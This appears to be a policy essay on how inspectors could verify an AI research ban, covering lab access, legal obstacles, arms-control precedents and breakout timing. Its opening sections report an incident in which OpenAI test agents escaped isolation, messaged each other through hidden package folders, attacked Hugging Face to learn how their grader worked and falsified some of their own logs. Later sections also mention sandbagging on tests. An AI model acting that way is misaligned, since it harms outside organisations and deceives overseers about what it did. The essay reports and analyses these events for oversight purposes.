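In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then Hugging Face had announced the breach.

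OpenAI later invited in METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can and cannot learn from a lab's records.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning step by step. They used these to work out how the agents had organised themselves. Many agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

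The agents had communicated by creating folders in a shared store of software packages, so an inspector who read every email and chat message at OpenAI would not have seen the conversation. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, where the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

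This partly supports AI Frontiers, because three outsiders reconstructed most of a very complicated event from files that OpenAI already had. But they knew which week to examine, and OpenAI set the scope, supplied the data and invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in what it had first provided. An inspector looking for a secret research project would have no date to start from and might face a lab that wanted the search to fail.

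METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgments during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Treaty inspectors with a right of entry would have less reason to hold back, but they would still need time. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of an incident, including finding out whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

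Outsiders also heard late about incidents at Anthropic. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Those tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The delay doesn't show when Anthropic itself found out.

A lab may also conceal an incident it knows about. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* describes a Reuters report that agents from OpenAI took over a German website and used it as a message board, and that company officials kept this secret. Inspectors with access to internal messages would be more likely to uncover a concealed incident than one nobody in the company had noticed.

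### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said his company would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

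Labs had given evaluators access before, but more briefly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The September promises went further by covering the companies' own conduct.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval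 to publish.

METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally protected documents or the models' architecture (how their parts are arranged). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Access to the architecture matters little to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model behaves badly, but it could be crucial to an inspector enforcing a research ban, because the ban might forbid new architectures.

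OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good results |
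| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, but thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

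That criticism seems fair as far as access goes. thezvi's later post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes the shortfall at both companies to their wish to protect intellectual property. If the companies withhold files from American nonprofits they chose themselves, they are likely to resist full access for Chinese inspectors even more strongly.

A law could give evaluators rights that no longer depend on each company's consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A domestic inspectorate of this kind could test many of the methods an international agreement would need, without giving a rival government any access.

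### Too much to read

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread.

Random sampling, which works well for checking declared chip use, would help less here. Suppose a secret project leaves 50 revealing documents among a million. Inspectors who read 10,000 at random would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of them, and they would still have to recognise it.

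AI Frontiers suggests that AI systems could do most of the reading. Suppose staff make 100,000 code changes a month, 100 of them forbidden, and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the forbidden changes but wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted ones. Inspectors would receive about 1,090 warnings a month, 90 of them about forbidden changes. Six inspectors could handle these by each examining about nine per working day.

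The example assumes that the reviewer makes its mistakes at random, but a lab that knew how the reviewer worked could write code to get past it. METR also had to rely on AI agents to analyse the OpenAI transcripts, and described the agents as often unreliable. AI Frontiers would let inspectors use the company's agents for some of the reading, but after the events of July, inspectors would be wise to bring their own.

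### What counts as forbidden research?

An improvement that makes a model cheaper to run for customers also lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. Inspectors could see every line of the code and still disagree about whether the agreement forbids the improvement. Scher deliberately leaves open where the line should be, and inspecting the whole lab would not settle the question.

Even a lab with full access to its own staff and files can struggle to determine how much AI contributes to its research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's discussion of this in a risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the results gave little information about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic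 had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

A limit on gains from post-training faces a similar problem, because inspectors would have to measure the gain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings outside the test. A lab could also have its model deliberately do badly on tests after training, so that the gain looked small.

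Negotiators could make rules easier to check by basing them on things inspectors can count. "No AI system may start a training run" is much clearer than "no research that advances the frontier", and inspectors could find most violations in access logs. But labs could still evade such rules. If agents may work alone for at most eight hours, a lab could stop each agent after seven hours and pass its notes to a new one. If AI systems may not start training runs, a person could approve every run they propose without reading the proposals.

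Scher proposes that labs register their research plans before starting work, so that inspectors can rule on doubtful cases in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for a lab caught doing unregistered work to claim a misunderstanding. Inspectors would still need to use judgment, because the effects of research are often hard to predict, and American and Chinese inspectors might judge the same plan differently.

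### Research moved elsewhere

A government could let inspectors into its best-known labs and move the forbidden work elsewhere. AI Frontiers argues that chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity data would reveal any large hidden project. This is a reasonable answer for a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, but it doesn't cover the small experiments that many new methods start from.

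Inspectors in the known labs might still notice missing researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. If thirty senior researchers left a Chinese lab within a few months and none appeared at another known employer, an American inspector would have good reason to ask where they were.

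That clue will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for any research ban. For now, a hidden project needs both chips and experts, and any of the experts might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a government could run the project with a copied model, a hidden cluster and a small staff to keep the machines working, so few people could expose it.

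## What stands in the way of inspecting private labs?

An inspector who can read a lab's code and messages well enough to catch forbidden research will also see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. The inspecting state must see enough to detect cheating without gaining too large a military advantage over the state it inspects, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

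After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though, in Coe and Vaynman's account, it had nothing to hide. It believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying.

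A simplified version of their model shows how the two conditions collide. Suppose a state is tempted to break an agreement in secret. In each period its attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and if it fails, the rival has a chance d of detecting it. The state loses its reward for complying, R, if the rival detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that nobody can hide a success. It will keep the agreement if:

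[p + d × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − k

G is the gain from succeeding and k is the cost of trying. (The full model also discounts future gains.)

As an invented example, suppose the two states together are 10 units better off with the agreement than without it, p is 10 percent, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is then 4. If satellites and spies give the rival a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation, the reward must be at least 14, which is more than the 10 units the states gain together. If inspectors raise the chance to 50 percent, a reward of 7.3 is enough, which leaves 2.7 for the rival. But if the rival could gain more than 2.7 by exploiting what its inspectors saw, it would do better by breaking the agreement. A state therefore can't always solve the problem by admitting more inspectors.

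AI makes both conditions harder to meet. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the premise that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. The same AI model might write software for a bank and plan operations for an army, so inspectors would have to look very closely. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

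### What a rival could learn in a lab

Some of a lab's secrets would be easier for an inspector to take than others. The weights of a finished model are the most valuable, because anyone who has them can run the model. They are too large to memorise or photograph, but copying a one-terabyte model over a typical 100-gigabit connection would take only about 80 seconds, so a lab would have to keep inspectors' equipment off its network. Inspectors wouldn't need a copy, since they could test the model on the lab's own machines.

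An inspector with engineering experience could remember the main idea behind a new training method after reading a page about it, and searching the inspector on the way out wouldn't reveal it. Even learning which experiments failed would save a rival months of work. Inspectors would need to read files on these methods and experiments to verify an agreement that restricts research, but might not need them to verify one that only caps compute.

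Inspections could expose data that belong to a lab's customers. The lab's servers may hold medical records, legal advice and the plans of competing companies, and some of its customers may be foreign governments. To find people who disguise AI research as ordinary requests, inspectors would need a person or a program to read those requests.

Military contracts are a further obstacle to inspection. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese inspector at any of these companies might learn what American commanders use AI for and where it falls short. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and a lab could move its military work to a separate building. But that building would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden training run, so inspectors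 would still need to count its chips or meter its power.

Inspectors with the access that AI Frontiers proposes would also learn how to attack a lab. The same commentary suggests that if either country refused or later withdrew access, the other could slow that country's work by sabotage, for example by corrupting the data used in a training run. A government whose inspectors had spent a year inside the lab would be much better at such sabotage. The access that makes the agreement work would therefore also make it less dangerous for the inspecting state to abandon it, which is the weakness that Coe and Vaynman describe.

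### Do the secrets leak anyway?

A commentary in AI Frontiers replies that inspection would do the labs little harm because a capable government can already take what it wants. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Foreign agents can bribe or threaten them. Hackers can break in through networking software or through spyware installed in hardware before delivery. The commentary cites no actual cases, but there are several.

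In 2023 a hacker read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal company forum. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while working with companies in China. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which uses one model's outputs to help train another.

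These cases show that labs already lose secrets, but they don't show that inspection would expose few new ones. Ding took files about hardware and the software that runs it. The hacker reportedly never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how the developer produced them. An inspector with a right to the records could ask for the parts that a thief didn't get and may not know are missing.

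Labs also behave as if they still have secrets to protect. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, a friendly American nonprofit, which would be strange if the company believed that Chinese intelligence already had it.

If governments really could steal everything, they would have less need of inspectors, because they could check each other's labs by espionage, as they once did with warships. The argument for openness becomes stronger once limits are in force, because a training method is worth less to a rival that has agreed not to use it. But the method would regain its value if the agreement collapsed, and the side with the more advanced labs would have given away more.

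### The Fourth Amendment

In the United States, an inspector needs both the president's agreement and a legal right to enter private property. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes, forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a judge's approval. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be jailed without first getting a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge.

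The ruling left the government with simple alternatives. An agency can issue a subpoena, often on a standard form and without evidence of a violation, and the owner can challenge it before handing anything over. If officers suspect tampering, they can guard the records until a hearing. For an AI lab, this might mean freezing a copy of its logs.

US courts allow inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, where owners can expect little privacy. The Supreme Court noted in 2015 that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger*, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

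Lower courts have stretched the category of closely regulated industries. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and therefore for most American frontier labs, used the *Burger* conditions in August to reject an argument against inspections of firearms dealers who work from home. Another court placed lobster fishing in the category and let the authorities track boats by GPS. Critics complain that the category now includes pharmacies, day care centers and jewellers, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). On 5 October the Supreme Court refused to hear the fisherman's appeal, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. A refusal doesn't endorse the lower court's reasoning, so the limits of the category remain unclear.

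It is doubtful that frontier AI would qualify today as a closely regulated industry that can be inspected without a warrant. A case summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center lists factors courts consider, including the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is, and whether other jurisdictions have similar rules. The danger from AI is a strong argument for close regulation, but the industry has hardly any history of inspection. The domestic inspectorate that Amodei and others want would start to create that history. Until then, an AI treaty would be safer in court if its implementing law provided for warrants.

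A lab's customers also have rights. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose constitutional protection for information they share with a company. Read broadly, the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018 and again in June 2026, when it refused to extend the doctrine to cellphone location data. Brown and Quinn (2026), in *How Justices Stayed Off The Geofence In Location Data Case*, read the June decision as support for protecting sensitive personal information in the cloud, though the decision left most other constitutional questions open. Conversations with a chatbot can be at least as revealing as a record of someone's movements, so a treaty that let foreign inspectors read them would probably be challenged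 in court.

### What Congress allowed chemical inspectors to do

Congress dealt with these problems in 1998, when it passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law, which is in the U.S. Code, lets international inspectors into private American companies.

The government must first ask the owner's permission, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, officials can then get an administrative warrant. They have to show a judge that the site is subject to inspection and that inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, and for that officials need probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. This standard would be hard to meet under an AI treaty. If China suspected an American lab because of a spy's report, it would have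 to reveal that information to an American judge or hope that other evidence was enough.

The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Labs with military contracts could easily fall under such an exception. China would presumably want the same right, and each country could then keep inspectors out of the buildings the other most wanted to see.

The U.S. law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts inspectors and what they can learn or take home. An FBI agent accompanies nearly every team, and no court can review the president's objection to an individual inspector. Inspectors can't see research or patent data unless the Convention requires access. If an AI law copied this rule, inspectors couldn't verify a ban on research unless the treaty expressly required access to research data. Samples can't leave the country for analysis. A similar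 rule for AI might forbid labs to send model files to a neutral data center abroad, even if the files were encrypted.

The law also lets a company sue the US government if an inspector discloses its secrets without permission. Once the company presents basic evidence of the disclosure, the government has to disprove the claim. The government can try to recover any money it pays, and it must impose sanctions of at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct made it liable. This would reassure an AI lab less, because a training method can spread by word of mouth. If a Chinese lab announced a similar method a year later, it might be impossible to show whether the method came from an inspector, a thief or the lab's own researchers.

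Finally, Congress barred the government from requiring people to waive a constitutional right connected with these inspections to get a federal contract or other benefit. A similar clause in an AI law would stop the government from making defence contracts conditional on a lab's consent to inspections.

### Chinese secrecy law and Chinese regulators

Chinese law gives companies reasons to refuse a foreign inspector. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law broadened the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, and a revised State Secrets Law followed in 2024. An engineer who answered an inspector's questions without permission could be prosecuted.

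But the Chinese government can lift these restrictions itself. An independent court is unlikely to stop it, and a lab would have little hope of resisting its orders. After it agreed in 2022 to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies, it revised its confidentiality rules to fit the agreement. An American president who wanted to admit inspectors, by contrast, might be blocked by the courts or Congress, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably question whether the United States would be able to keep its promises. American negotiators would worry that the Chinese government could tell a lab's staff what to say to inspectors, since it has the power to make the lab admit them.

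Chinese regulators already have some of the powers an inspectorate would need. Poe Zhao, an analyst of the Chinese technology industry, told The Indian Express that regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind generative AI services offered to the public. Some security assessments take place before launch. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and calls for developers to check safety during training. The framework is only guidance, and no rule gives an outside evaluator continuing access to a lab.

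These powers depend on a company offering a service to the public in mainland China, so a model that a lab keeps for its own research may fall outside them. Zhao adds that simply publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service. China would need new rules to inspect research, though not necessarily a new regulator.

### Data centers in third countries

A Chinese company may rent chips in Malaysia from a cloud provider headquartered in Singapore. An American inspector would need the Malaysian government's permission to enter and the provider's cooperation to see its records. The provider might know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, but not what the customer ran on them. The customer's logs might be in Beijing, where Chinese law restricts their release.

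The INF Treaty offers a precedent for solving part of this problem. The United States had missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, which were not parties to the treaty. In December 1987, those five countries signed a separate agreement with Washington to let Soviet inspectors in. A US–China agreement could similarly require each side to use data centers only in countries that had agreed to inspection. For American labs, that would require agreements with the many countries where they rent or own capacity.

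Cloud providers may be more willing to submit a confidential report than to allow a visit. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes that developers or data center operators give a central authority a full list of their hardware, including chips, memory and networking equipment. The authority would keep the list secret, as the IAEA does with states' nuclear declarations. Krawec thinks confidentiality might make companies more willing to take part, but considers the idea hardly feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. She thinks companies might volunteer some information sooner to avoid stricter laws. Voluntary reports would help a verifier only if other evidence could show what companies had left out.

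### Why the chemical industry accepted inspection

Chemical companies, like AI labs, feared that inspectors would leave with their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addressed this with managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and restrict chemical tests to showing whether a listed substance is present. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening every one. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

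Some of this would transfer to an AI lab. Suppose a lab has 100 code repositories and a forbidden project uses five of them. Inspectors who open 20 at random would have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and the other 80 repositories would stay closed. The host could provide a reading room without phones or cameras and let only one inspector see the most sensitive files. But logging off the computers would make little sense, because they contain most of what the inspectors came to see.

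Governments tested chemical weapons inspections before they finished the treaty. Several ran trials at civilian chemical plants, and Britain staged practice challenge inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s. The British trials helped make managed access workable and persuaded officials that they could protect unrelated military secrets during inspections. Chemical companies also advised negotiators for years, which helped shape the rules the companies would later follow.

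Chemical companies also had a financial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, because occasional inspections would cost them less than losing exports. The Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American industry's main association warned that staying out could cost its members about $600 million a year in exports.

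### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

Negotiators spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft protocol of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept random visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to expose cheats while putting defence and commercial secrets at risk. The talks ended without an agreement.

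Some governments also held trial inspections for the protocol. The Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held several at pharmaceutical and biotechnology sites. The British trials suggested that inspectors could do useful work without taking commercial secrets, if the company had time to prepare and could manage the inspectors' access. These results deserve some caution because the hosts were cooperative, the governments involved generally favoured inspections, and the companies weren't hiding a weapons programme.

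The sceptics had better evidence from Iraq. UN inspectors first visited a plant at Al Hakam in 1991, which Iraq said made animal feed. It took them until 1995 to establish that the plant had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons, after they traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Inspectors visiting a chemical plant can often settle whether a listed substance is present, but at a biological plant they may find only ordinary fermenters, and the owner can destroy or regrow the germs within days.

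Biological samples were also more sensitive than chemical ones. A drug company may have spent years developing the microbe that makes its product, and a rival could grow its own supply from a few cells. American drug companies strongly opposed random visits for this reason. Unlike the chemical treaty, the draft offered companies no large export market in return for accepting inspections.

The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small factory that could produce germs, to study the threat. Officials considered this work defensive and legal. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, and even if they had agreed, they would have learned which threats the United States was preparing for.

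Unlike the biological protocol, the chemical treaty therefore had a useful test at the plant, a trade penalty for countries that stayed out, and an industry that wanted it to succeed. The biological protocol also threatened government programmes as well as companies. Commercial secrecy alone can't explain the different outcomes, because both industries had secrets, and trials suggested that managed access could protect many of them.

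A ban on AI research looks more like the biological case because a model can be copied from a single file, inspection results may be ambiguous, and the same labs work for the military. A cap on compute is closer to the chemical case, since inspectors can count chips and compare the total with a threshold. Governments could add a trade penalty by refusing to sell chips to countries that reject inspection, although this would become less effective as China makes more of its own.

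The United States could also run trials at home before it negotiates. One team of Americans could play the foreign inspectors and look for a planted violation in a lab. A second team could then question them to learn which secrets they had picked up. Such trials would measure the share of violations found and the amount of sensitive information lost in finding them, two figures that the present argument lacks.

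### What the European Union can already examine

The European Union has given itself the power to examine foreign labs without a treaty. Its AI Act applies to any general-purpose AI model offered on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. Stricter duties apply to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules in several steps:

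1. It can require a company to provide documents and information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the company risks a fine if its answer is false or misleading.
2. If the answer isn't enough, or independent scientists warn of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.
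3. It can tell the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.
4. It can fine a company that breaks the rules or denies access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. Losing access to a market of about 450 million people could cost more. The same kind of leverage gave American inspectors access to Chinese audit files, and it applies to both American and Chinese developers.

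Companies can still avoid some of the pressure. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe because it considered the rules too unpredictable. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

The Commission's information requests have already caused friction with Washington under an older law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2025 it ordered X, the American social network, to hand over internal documents about the system that recommends posts and to preserve records of future changes to that system. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the country. If an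 ally's request for documents can provoke this reaction, a Chinese request for training code would need much stronger political support.

The AI Act also leaves out much of what a treaty would have to cover. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and models used only for research before they reach the market. It would mostly not apply to a lab that ran a powerful model only for its own researchers. For the models it does cover, regulators rely on documents and remote access, and inspectors have no express right to work inside a lab. The Act is therefore a good test of whether foreign regulators can obtain confidential technical information from AI companies and keep it safe, but not of whether they would find a company or a government that was hiding a project.

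### Who would do the inspecting?

Inspectors would have to understand the work well enough to recognise a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms control bodies usually recruit from fields where, unlike in AI, private employers offer few alternatives. By their figures, even the lowest-paid senior engineer at a frontier lab may earn nearly four times as much as the best-paid IAEA or OPCW inspector, and the highest-paid more than twenty times as much.

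The total cost would be manageable. Two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 4 percent of the price of a single data center with 100,000 H100s. But international organisations have fixed salary scales, and member governments might not want to pay an AI inspector ten times as much as a nuclear inspector. A new body could set its own scale, as some national regulators do.

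Some AI specialists will work for a government for less than companies pay. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although its advertised research salaries go up to about £145,000. Some engineers have already earned enough from company shares to accept a lower salary, and others are worried about where the technology is heading. The institute also offers them interesting research and access to unreleased models. But an inspectorate might find it harder to keep staff who spend their days comparing logs with declarations.

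An inspectorate would also need far more people than the best-known precedents suggest. The OPCW, for example, has only about 100 inspectors for the whole world. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would still have to check their warnings, interview staff and defend an accusation in front of two hostile governments. Inspectors would also need regular time away from inspections to do research, because specialists who stopped would soon fail to recognise the newest methods. The OPCW's seven-year limit on service would be a poor rule to copy.

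Each government would want to vet the inspectors it admitted, because those most likely to spot an illegal training method would also be the most able to remember it and rebuild it at home. American officials would probably reject a Chinese inspector with links to the military or to a competing lab, which could exclude many of the most qualified candidates. China would have similar objections to former OpenAI employees. Barring inspectors from working for an AI developer for two years after they leave the job would protect the labs, but it would also make the job less attractive to anyone who hoped to return to industry.

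## How quickly must a violation be found?

Detection helps only if the other side can still respond. Suppose China discovered that an American lab had spent a year secretly training a forbidden model. The discovery would be very useful if China could still restart its own development and keep up, but almost useless if the American lead was already decisive.

In arms control, a breakout is a secret or sudden dash for a decisive lead. The response window is the time a state has to act against a rival's breakout before losing its position.

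### Deadlines for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have long worked to deadlines based on this idea. The IAEA starts from the "conversion time", its estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. In its 2001 glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon, so it lacks only the plutonium or uranium.

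| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The deadlines match the conversion times only roughly. Inspectors who noticed missing plutonium metal after 29 days would meet their deadline, but the state could have finished the bomb's parts about three weeks earlier, though it would still have to assemble them. The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times but defines detection time more flexibly, as the time available to catch a particular step on a state's path to a bomb.

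Specialists have long disagreed about how much speed matters. Jennekens and Lovett reported in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (1989) that many member states put more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material than on deterrence through early detection. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, the IAEA in practice gives more weight to whether a bomb's worth of material is missing than to how soon inspectors would notice. Detection deadlines also don't help with material inspectors don't know about, as in Iraq before 1991.

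An AI agreement would also need deadlines for finding violations, but they would be harder to set. The time it takes to machine plutonium stays the same from year to year, whereas a developer can train a model faster by using more chips.

### Catching up with a paused leader

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how the response window would change during a pause. Gan models two countries that have stopped frontier development, one six months behind the other. The follower then secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused.

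The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. If the gap were 100 points, diffusion would close about 11 points in the first month, but only about one point a month once the gap had fallen to 10. The follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, so it takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that was six months ahead.

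To stay in front, the leader has to find the breakout and restart its own programme before then:

time to detect + time to restart < catch-up time

The response window is the catch-up time minus the restart time. The main example sets the restart time to zero, so the window is the full 12 months. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a proposed US–China pause called Plan A, estimated both the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time by judgment, and nobody has measured either.

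### Four outcomes

A country deciding whether to break out has to compare four outcomes. Gan gives both countries the same values.

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries keep the pause | C | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 in this example and strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four values follow:

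C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

These values create a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would gain most from a breakout that went unanswered.

The agreement also depends on R being larger than S. A country that discovers a breakout can restart its own programme and get 1.0 (R), or keep waiting and get 0.6 (S). With these payoffs it would restart, and its rival knows that. If a race were dangerous enough, the country might prefer to wait, so discovering the breakout would not change its behaviour.

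### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a continuing violation. The exposure could come at any moment, so the chance that none comes within a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country that breaks out gets T if the monitors find nothing in time and R if they do. It will keep the agreement if:

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

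The cost of monitoring drops out of this comparison because the country pays it either way. Rearranging gives the minimum rate of findings:

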